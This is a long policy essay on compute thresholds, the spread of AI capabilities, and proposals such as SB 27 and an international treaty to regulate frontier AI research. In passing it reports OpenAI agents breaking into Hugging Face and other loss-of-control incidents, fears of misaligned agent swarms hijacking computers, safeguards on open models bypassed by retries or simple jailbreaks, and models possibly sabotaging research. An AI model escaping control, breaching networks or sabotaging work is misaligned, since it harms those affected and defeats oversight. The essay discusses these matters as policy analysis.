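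The EU Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model that falls below the threshold. Caputo doubts that this will help much in practice. Officials have to know that a model exists and have time to examine it, which is manageable with a few famous companies but much harder with dozens. He therefore expects the 10^25 threshold to decide most cases, even though it is only a presumption under the Act. He recommends that regulators also track data, inference compute and new algorithms, and require more transparency from developers.

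Developments over the next two years partly confirmed this. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. It also reports that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models brought as large an improvement as the Transformer architecture did. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

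But the compute used in the largest training runs is still growing about 5-fold a year, and some of that growth is in post-training. Growth in post-training is less of a problem for a law like SB 53, which counts fine-tuning toward the total, than for a threshold based on pre-training alone, which Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) helps explain how compute can remain important and still be a poor guide to which models are dangerous. In its data, the training compute of the top-scoring models rose almost 5,000-fold, far more than the estimated gains from better methods. Better methods mattered much more for small models that reached a given score with little compute. Training compute is therefore quite good at identifying the models likely to set new records, but much worse at identifying every model that has reached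 a fixed level of ability, which is what a regulator needs to do when that ability is dangerous.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler support compute as a first filter because it is easy to count and known early, even if it doesn't measure danger well. EU legislators also relied on compute being known early, since companies allocate it before training starts (AI Act preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise recommends compute mainly as an initial measure for identifying models that need further evaluation. Ansari criticizes existing rules but agrees that compute is a useful first screen.

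It matters that developers count the compute themselves, because a filter that relied on outsiders' estimates would work badly near the threshold. When Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores and compared the results with known figures, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, an error that can easily put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

For the filter to work, the threshold has to be low enough that dangerous models don't slip under it before the regulator next reviews it. If the reviews are t years apart, this means:

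T ≤ C0 / g^t

With C0 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and two years between reviews, the threshold could be no higher than 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP at g = 3, 5 × 10^24 at g = 10, or 2 × 10^23 at g = 50. The last of these would cover many models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 that were probably above 10^23 FLOP.

A low threshold is tolerable only if crossing it places few demands on the developer. If a startup with a harmless model only has to notify the regulator and run a short set of tests, it can do that and carry on. If crossing the threshold triggers audits and a full safety framework, compute alone decides who faces the full requirements, and Sacks's complaint about small companies applies. The regulator also needs enough staff to review the models that cross the threshold and clear most of them.

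Some dangerous models will still fall below the compute threshold, so the rules need another way to cover them. The Commission's power to designate smaller models could do this if the Commission has enough information and staff, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

A threshold must meet much stricter conditions if it is meant to prevent dangerous models rather than find them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers an international agreement that would ban training above a certain amount of compute. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, says such a threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and no model that people can train below the threshold is dangerous. A threshold used only to find dangerous models can still work with a few exceptions to the second condition, but a ban may not, because nobody can be sure of deleting every copy of a dangerous model.

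Both uses of compute eventually fail if efficiency keeps improving. Barnett's example of the end point is a dangerous model trainable on a single consumer graphics card. A card that sustains 10^14 operations a second does about 3 × 10^21 in a year. If training the model initially takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the crossing-time formula gives about 11 years at g = 3 and about 5 years at g = 10. Gains that large may never materialise, and Gundlach and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that the historical pace will last. Still, 5 to 11 years isn't long for a law, and compute would stop being a useful filter well before then, once a cluster of a few hundred cards was enough.

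## Does keeping up with a fixed level of danger force a rule to cover ever more people?

A regulator could keep a compute threshold up to date by lowering it every year as methods improve. The rule would still cover the same dangerous ability, but it would apply to more and more people, eventually including owners of ordinary computers. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in September 2026 that AI regulation is heading this way. A regime that began with a few frontier companies could end up covering most software and hardware.

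### Hanson's argument

Hanson was answering people who fear that AI systems will escape human control and who want strong global rules to prevent it. Most of them would regulate only frontier companies for now, and some think a treaty between the United States and China would be enough. The argument against them has five premises:

1. The cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over the last four years. Hanson's range is threefold to thirtyfold.
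2. As the cost falls, more countries, companies and other organisations can afford to build, buy or rent AI of any given power.
3. A rule that keeps the same controls on AI of a given power must therefore expand quickly, with no obvious limit. Inspectors could start with AI chips and data centres but would soon have to look at other hardware.
4. No natural line separates AI from other software. Today's best systems share a particular structure, but other structures may work too, and a rule for any system that powerfully helps people do things could cover most programs.
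5. Regulatory agencies tend to expand their scope even when public opinion and technology stay the same.

Hanson also expects the rules to last. Calling them a "pause" suggests that a solution is coming, but Hanson sees little reason to expect dramatic progress in controlling AI. Hanson concedes, though, that a bad enough problem can justify an unreliable and damaging remedy, so the case for the rules depends largely on how likely and how serious an escape would be.

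An invented example shows how fast the numbers could grow. Suppose five organisations can build a certain dangerous model today, and the number grows as fast as the cost falls. That would happen if ten times as many organisations can spend $100 million as can spend $1 billion, and so on down the scale. With f as the yearly growth factor, the number after t years is:

N = 5 × f^t

| Yearly growth (f) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach 1,000 |
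|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 150 | 4,500 | 135,000 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 2.3 years |
| 3 | 15 | 45 | 135 | 4.8 years |
| 1.5 | 8 | 11 | 17 | 13 years |

At a slower rate, the rule still comes to cover more developers, but later. The delay matters a lot in practice, because an agency with 13 years to prepare for its thousandth developer can hire and learn as the industry grows, which an agency with two years can't do.

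Hanson's tenfold figure is for using AI, while most frontier laws apply to the companies that train it. Training has also become cheaper, because methods improve and chips cost less. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year. They also cite an estimate that the computation available per dollar doubles about every two years, or grows 1.4-fold a year. Together with efficiency gains of 3- to 10-fold a year, this cuts the cost of training about 4- to 14-fold a year. So tenfold is plausible for training too, if a bit high.

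It is less certain that falling training costs will make the rule cover more people. Many organisations that could afford to train a dangerous model will never do it, because they can rent a better one. But people who want the dangerous capability may be able to get it without training a model.

### How quickly abilities spread

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download a model, modify it and run it on their own hardware. A single release can spread an ability from a few companies to thousands of people in a day. The smooth growth shown in the table is much too slow for these models.

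How far open models trail the best closed ones depends on the test:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.
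- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, also on a general index. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an estimate of about three months from October 2025.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on how long a task the models can complete.
- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.
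- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached that figure in October for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu.
- *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide to what a model can do on unfamiliar problems, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. If so, general-purpose open models are somewhat further behind than the headline figures suggest. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, is the most recent evidence on hacking. On three new simulated networks, Kimi matched a closed model from June about five months after that model's release. Neither model got through the hardest network. AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since July.

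All of these lags start when a closed model becomes available, but its developer may have known about the ability before then, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can take them back. People copy the files and run them on private machines, where no company can monitor use, ban an account or install a better filter. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". Safeguards trained into the model travel with it, but users can often remove them. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just tried again a few times. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic,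 which competes with Zhipu, but their result fits AISI's experience.

Running these models is also cheap. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model got less far, so the costs aren't directly comparable. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within about a year.

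This pattern depends on a few companies continuing to give away models that cost them over $100 million to train. They may stop if training costs rise into the billions, or the Chinese government may stop them. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A government that wanted to slow the spread of these models could do so considerably by regulating the few companies that publish them, a much smaller group than the people who download them. This would work only until many other companies can afford to train and publish comparable models.

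### Three things a rule could hold constant

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of target. A frontier target is whatever the best models can do at the time, and a fixed-capability target is one particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. The cost of reaching the frontier keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Toner uses this distinction to argue for restricting an ability for a limited time while society prepares for it.

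| Approach | Who falls under it | What goes uncovered | Enforcement it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control a fixed level of danger | Everyone who can reach that level, a growing group | On paper nothing, in practice whoever the inspectors can't find | Checks on chips and data centres, later on ordinary computers |
| Control only the current frontier | A few leading developers | Older models, even if they are still dangerous | Tests and audits at a few companies |
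| Restrict for a limited time | Leading developers, and others about to release a comparable model | Everything at that level once the time is up | Control of access and release for months or years, plus a large effort on defences |

Controlling a fixed level of danger fits the purpose of most safety rules, since an ability that could kill thousands of people this year could still do so next year. Toner's objection is that enforcement would have to reach more and more people. If making a small nuclear weapon took less uranium every year, governments could at first track large stocks of uranium and the plants that enrich it. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

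Even real nuclear controls have required an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The paper describes those controls as at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. AI has a similar bottleneck only as long as dangerous models need huge clusters of specialized chips.

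Enforcement would then intrude far more on civil liberties. An inspector can check a data centre without learning much about anyone's private life. To check a home computer, the inspector would need to see what its owner runs on it, and most owners would be playing games, editing video or doing their accounts. The state would be searching millions of people to find the few who were breaking the rule, and would probably still miss some of them.

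### Letting older levels go free

Controlling only frontier models avoids having to regulate ever more people. This approach makes sense if leading developers stay ahead and their better models can protect everyone else from weaker ones.

Pilz and colleagues explain why leaders may stay ahead even as cheaper training gives everyone access to more ability. A given ability costs less, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more ability, so the leaders advance too (the performance effect).

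For example, suppose a leading laboratory spends $1 billion on a model, a mid-sized company spends $100 million and a small group spends $10 million. If costs fall tenfold a year, the company can match the laboratory's current model after one year and the group can match it after two. By then the laboratory can buy for $1 billion what would have cost $100 billion at the start. If budgets stay constant and everyone has the same methods, the crossing-time formula for thresholds also gives the follower's lag, with the two budgets in place of C0 and T. If costs fall only threefold a year, the small group needs about four years instead of two. Faster progress therefore shortens the time between the first dangerous model and a widely available one. Leaders can lengthen the lag by spending more or keeping their methods secret. Followers can shorten it by copying, which may partly explain why open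 models are only months behind.

A lead in AI capability improves safety only if it can be used for protection. A leading model might find software flaws and help to fix them before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues describe several situations in which this wouldn't work well. If an ability has a ceiling, as reading handwritten digits does at close to 100% accuracy, followers catch up. In biology, attack may be easier than defence, so a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed. Some dangers may also first appear in models trained with far less compute than those at the frontier. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year.

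The Trump administration's voluntary framework of August 2026 is close to a frontier-only rule. It reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An open model a few months behind the leaders can be just as useful to a criminal as a closed model the government reviewed earlier.

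Hanson accepts that regulating only the frontier might make sense if more powerful systems can restrain less powerful ones. But Hanson points out that this approach stays narrow only while the frontier keeps moving. If regulation holds back the most powerful models, other developers catch up, and the rule has to cover each one that does.

This seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to pause frontier AI by regulating a few companies, because a cap on ability is a fixed-capability target. Pilz and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about a pause agreed among developers. It works while few of them have the dangerous ability, but a long pause would need global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and even that might not be enough. With open models three to seven months behind, the first newcomers could catch up within a year, though they might take longer than the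 current lag suggests, since a pause would leave them with no newer models to copy.

### Using the time before an ability spreads

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period before an ability becomes widely available. In that period, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For hacking, Toner's examples include helping power and water operators improve their security, building frontier models into defensive software, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biology, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease and preparing vaccines. Toner says the lists are sketches by a non-expert.

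In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also urge governments to put more into adaptation. Much as Hanson does, they argue that controlling which systems people build and how those systems spread gets harder as the number of developers grows. They add that such control blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

A buffer runs from the first clear forecast of a dangerous ability to the day it is widely available, so it can be longer than the lag between closed and open models. Better forecasting starts it earlier. Toner thought the buffer for help with known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices. Keeping new models private for a while makes the buffer end later, and Toner supports targeted restrictions for this purpose. Toner opposes a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr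 Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, securing model parameters and adding safeguards.

Defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview, for example, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues describe this early access as a head start of about five months, which ended when GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to anyone.

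However, finding a flaw doesn't protect users until the fix reaches their computers, and attackers can exploit a published fix before then. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet shipped to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Defenders also have access to open models. The Next Web recounts that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

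Five months is enough to patch a browser but not to replace the control systems of a power grid, let alone develop a universal flu vaccine. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, and is pessimistic about our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, with no warning period.

Adaptation can also infringe on civil liberties. Pilz and colleagues note that protecting people from AI-driven manipulation may require monitoring private messages. But most of Toner's measures, such as stockpiles and better software, don't involve monitoring anyone.

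Toner's proposal only partly answers Hanson, because it concerns misuse, while Hanson was writing about AI systems that escape control. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against machines more capable than people. A frontier rule could still be enough if an escaped system is dangerous only when it is stronger than the systems defending against it. But if every model above some level of ability is uncontrollable, the danger again begins at a fixed level, which more people will be able to reach as costs fall.

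### Control at the chip supply

Another reply to Hanson is that governments can regulate the hardware without watching its users. Scott Alexander makes this case in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), a defence of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to limit AI development together. Under the plan, AI chip factories, the companies that buy the chips and the data centres that house them would register and accept inspections. Data centres that train models would also publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs.

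Alexander compares this with the rules for addictive medicines. American factories and pharmacies that handle Xanax must register and be inspected, which is a nuisance for doctors and patients but hasn't produced a police state. AI chips should be easier to control because fewer, larger companies make them. This also weakens Hanson's claim that global AI rules would in effect need a world government, at least while a few countries control most of the supply.

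Phones and laptops would be exempt at first. Alexander cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. The largest successful training run spread across different locations has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to double, governments could limit and tax it, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they can't train AI. Alexander expects that point to come in the mid-2030s if current trends continue.

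But better algorithms have the same effect as more hardware, and they could bring the date forward a lot. Suppose the world has 8 billion phones and computers, so that 5% is 400 million. If the compute needed to match today's frontier falls threefold a year, and scattered devices benefit as much as data centres, the number of devices needed after five years is about 1.6 million. At tenfold a year, it is 4,000. Plan A would also help outsiders make these savings, because it would require companies to publish their algorithms so that power doesn't concentrate in one of them.

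Alexander acknowledges real losses of freedom, including a ban on training new open-weight models after 2030. The redesigned chips may reduce freedom more than Alexander recognizes. Graphics and AI training use much of the same arithmetic, so a chip would have to do both badly or check what its owner is running. Alexander answers such worries partly by pointing out that people already live with a lot of surveillance. Banks check their customers' transactions, and about a dozen OpenAI staff debated whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police, months before that user killed eight people in Canada. This is a fair point about double standards but a weak reason to accept more monitoring.

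Toner's distinction helps show what chip controls can and can't do. They can limit how many companies assemble hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, as a frontier rule requires, but they can't stop someone with eight graphics cards in a basement from running a model that was at the frontier a year or two ago.

### Which premises carry the conclusion

The evidence for falling costs is strong, and open-weight releases spread abilities faster than falling costs alone would. Hanson's claim that the edge of AI is blurry adds less to the argument, because a law can set a compute threshold or name a dangerous ability without deciding what counts as AI, and legislators draw arbitrary lines all the time. The blurry edge would become a serious problem only once ordinary computers could train dangerous models. Agencies do tend to expand, but a law can restrain them, as the FRONTIER Act would by barring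 its regulator from lowering the thresholds.

The conclusion depends mostly on treating a fixed level of AI power as a fixed level of danger. For hacking, the danger from a given level of power can change. A model that could break into most hospitals in April is less dangerous in December if the hospitals have fixed their software, so a regulator could stop controlling models at that level without accepting more harm. A rule that held danger constant might even cover fewer people over time.

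Good defences against engineered pathogens, and against models that nobody can control above a certain level, may take many years or never arrive. In those cases Hanson's argument largely holds, and governments would have to keep widening their controls or accept a growing risk. Chip controls would delay that choice by some years.

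## Can AI research be regulated as well as deployment?

A government that can't stop a dangerous ability from spreading might still delay it by regulating the research that produces it. Few laws regulate such research, but in December 2026 a California senator introduced a bill that would limit how much computing power the largest developers devote to research and how soon they may use a new model to build the next one.

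### Why rules usually start at release

Releases are much easier to regulate than research because a release has a date, a customer and a finished model that outsiders can test. A research team may run hundreds of small experiments in a week without knowing which will matter, so a regulator approving research in advance would have to judge ideas instead of products. Most of the harm from software also used to come from products, so rules about releases missed little of it.

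Regulating only deployment now misses more, partly because models can do harm while their developers are still testing them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had failed to adequately secure and monitor its tests. OpenAI has since acknowledged 79 other incidents involving loss of control over models or access to outside networks. So a state can take legal action over research without a special AI law, but only after something has gone wrong.

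Automated AI research is a bigger problem for a release-only rule, because a company that uses its best model to build a better one could go through several generations without releasing anything. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Under a release-only rule, regulators might not hear of such a model until its developer decided to sell it.

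Strict release rules could even encourage companies to keep models internal, if a company must complete months of audits before selling a model but faces no requirements when using it for research.

Existing law regulates internal use only lightly. Even California, which requires quarterly risk summaries, lets a developer specify another reasonable schedule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

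### What the EU exempts as research

The EU AI Act has two research exemptions. One covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, such as a model that a university trains and uses only to study proteins. The other covers research, testing and development on any system before it goes on the market or into service, so a company could spend two years developing a hiring tool under it.

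The company loses the exemption when it sells the tool or starts using it to hire its own staff. It can also lose the exemption earlier if it tests the tool in real-world conditions, such as on actual applicants. The university would lose its exemption if it offered the protein model to a drug company as a commercial service.

The boundary is less clear for general-purpose models. Some duties begin with the pre-training run and so apply during development. But the Act's preamble says the duties for these models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that a model that designs training experiments fits this description or exists solely for scientific research.

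A regulator could reply that research on the next commercial model is essential to the company's products, and Kwon and Casper's broad but untested reading of the Act would support this. Legislators wrote the exemptions to protect the freedom of science, but the exemptions may also cover automated AI research.

### California's SB 27

State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December, the same day as AB 1. Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project are sponsoring it. Some colleagues want to go further, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

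The most detailed account of SB 27 so far comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, published by the AI Futures Project. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. Its main provisions are:

- **Coverage.** The limits apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Spending includes compute and staff pay. Becker says this means the five labs moving fastest, but he hasn't named them.
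- **Compute cap.** These developers could use no more than a set percentage of their compute for frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents.
- **Deployment lag.** For a set period after the last change to a frontier model's parameters, the developer could train it further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs or trains frontier models.
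- **Monthly reports.** Developers would publish what their frontier models can do, how they divide their compute, and the results of staff surveys, including how much AI speeds up employees' work.

Under the lag, a company could sell a new model to the public on the first day, but its own research staff would have to wait to use it.

From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the pace of AI progress in other ways. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options.

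The draft of SB 27 omits its most important numbers, the percentage for the cap and the length of the lag. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater, but that percentage is also blank. Becker says the cost of independent evaluation is still undecided. It is hard to say yet how strict the bill is, because a two-week lag would make it a very different law than a one-year lag would.

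The cap and the lag would begin on 1 April 2027. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January, less than three months earlier. The April date would almost certainly require an urgency clause, as would a quick start for AB 1.

### What a compute cap does

Suppose a company uses 60% of its compute for research and the state caps the share at 30%. Its research compute halves immediately. But if its total compute doubles every year, its research compute returns to the old level after one year and keeps doubling. The cap delays the growth of its research compute by a year, and the delay doesn't increase unless the state lowers the cap.

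A cap on the share of chips used for research also favors companies with many customers. Under a 30% cap, a company with a million chips could use 300,000 of them for research. A newer laboratory with 200,000 chips could use 60,000 for research, and might not have enough customers to use the other 140,000. Mowshowitz supports SB 27, but reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon has mixed feelings about it because of these caps.

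Lawmakers could cap the absolute amount of research compute instead. That would slow the largest companies more and wouldn't reward a company for buying extra chips to serve customers. But the cap would become outdated faster as chips and methods improved.

### How a small new model could get around the lag

Lifland and colleagues' main objection is that the lag and the cap don't cover work with models trained on less than 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore do its AI research with smaller models, and better methods might make a new small model more capable than the older, larger one that the lag allows.

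Suppose a company finishes a model in January using 4 × 10^25 FLOP. With a nine-month lag, its researchers can't use the model until October. That month the company also finishes a smaller model using 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which researchers can use immediately because it is just under the threshold. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, it improves by a factor of 10^0.75, or about 5.6, in nine months. The smaller model is then about as capable as one trained with January's methods on 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which makes it more capable than the January model.

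The table gives the largest older model that the new small model could match, for three lags and three rates within Epoch AI's estimated range.

| Yearly efficiency gain | 3-month lag | 9-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 10 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| 50 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^26 |

A longer lag makes the exemption more valuable to the company, because the permitted large model is older. The exemption therefore limits how long a lag can be effective, and the crossing-time formula gives that limit, with 10^25 FLOP as the threshold. For the January model, the limit is ln(4) / ln(10) = 0.6 years, or about seven months. If the yearly gain is 3 rather than 10, it is about 15 months. Extending the lag further has no effect, because a small model can do the same work before the lag ends.

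Lifland and colleagues think algorithmic progress is probably already fast enough for this to undermine a lag of several months. That seems right for a company whose large models are not far above the threshold. It is less clear for a company that trains with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, because a small model would need about 1.7 years to catch up even if algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year. But the lag is meant for a time when AI speeds up AI research, and efficiency could then improve much faster than it has so far.

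They recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it wouldn't burden startups, because the lag applies only to very large developers, but it could disrupt their harmless work, such as using a small new model to filter training data. A better revision might apply the lag to any model that outperforms the best one the company is already allowed to use for research. That would require capability tests, but a company with a $1 billion research budget can afford them.

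Only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP counts toward the $1 billion, so a company might escape both limits by shifting its research to smaller models.

Their other main worry is that the bill will do too little and come too late. One member of the group thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will surpass the best human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the limits would begin. The others expect it later that year. They still hope the bill could provide more time, perhaps as much as a year, though they call that estimate quite optimistic.

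### Two weeks or three months

Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones, and the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei has suggested that legislation require a longer wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days according to Patel. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested perhaps nine months.

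A longer wait means fewer generations of models per year. Suppose each model helps to build the next, and the company doesn't start on the next one until the wait is over. The number of generations per year is then 365 divided by the sum of the build time and the wait, in days.

| Wait | Generations per year if building takes 90 days | If building takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 36.5 |
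| 14 days | 3.5 | 15.2 |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 270 days | 1.0 | 1.3 |

A 14-day wait barely affects a company that needs three months to build a model. If AI cuts the build time to ten days, the same wait more than halves the pace, but the company can still produce 15 generations a year. A 90-day wait would limit it to four a year, however quickly it built them. Lifland and colleagues therefore think a lag works well after AI has taken over research, while a compute cap slows progress immediately.

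The calculation overstates the effect, because a company can continue its research with older models during the wait. But even 14 days gives evaluators some time to find out whether a model might sabotage the research it is about to do.

The gap between 14 and 90 days makes commercial sense, because a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, while a law would make them all wait. But Anthropic can change its own rule whenever it likes, as it has done with its safety policy.

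Anthropic has also taken more costly steps. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any specific incident. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work.

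In his November essay, Amodei proposes speed limits on self-improvement and a block on training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The block would regulate research, since it could stop a training run before there was a model to release. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first.

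### An international limit on training and research

Researchers at MIRI want a halt that could last for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains their draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty aims to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until it can be built safely.

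The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Both limits are far below SB 27's threshold, which would exempt research under 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would rule out new training runs of that size.

Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in monitored facilities. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 7.9 × 10^15 operations per second. They would reach the 10^22 limit in about 15 days but need four years to reach 10^24, so an unmonitored cluster couldn't easily complete a banned run.

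Limits on training would not be enough if methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 FLOP after 4.2 years (ln(100) / ln(3)), and anyone could then train it without approval. At a tenfold yearly gain, this would happen after two years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency, citing an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2.

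The treaty would therefore restrict four kinds of research:

- Training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or greatly reduce the compute it needs.
- Methods for training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the compute limits.
- Better ways to manufacture AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and open it to review. They would have to stop prohibited research and bar anyone from funding, teaching or publishing it. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate models, would stay legal if it didn't advance general cognitive abilities.

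The treaty distinguishes research by its likely effect, not by the method or the researcher's employer. This works in easy cases. The treaty allows a better model of ocean currents and bans a recipe for training chatbots with a tenth of the compute. But effects are hard to predict. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 in a paper mainly about machine translation, which looked like a specific application. Under the treaty, they could have published it in good faith, and the international body would have recognized its importance too late.

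The body could ask researchers to consult it before publishing anything close to the boundary, and the treaty provides for it to answer their questions. That would catch some cases, but many researchers would have to ask permission for work that turned out to be harmless. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that the restrictions might have to be fairly broad within AI. They also acknowledge a lack of political will for their treaty.

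### Free speech and administrative law

A ban on publishing research would face serious challenges in American courts, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the likely ones. Scher also worked on the treaty, so the paper's warnings about research restrictions do not come from an opponent.

The First Amendment protects academic research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. An order that stops people from publishing is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. To defend it, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A general worry that many small advances will add up to something dangerous probably wouldn't meet that test. The government might have a better case for blocking publication of a specific discovery that posed an imminent danger.

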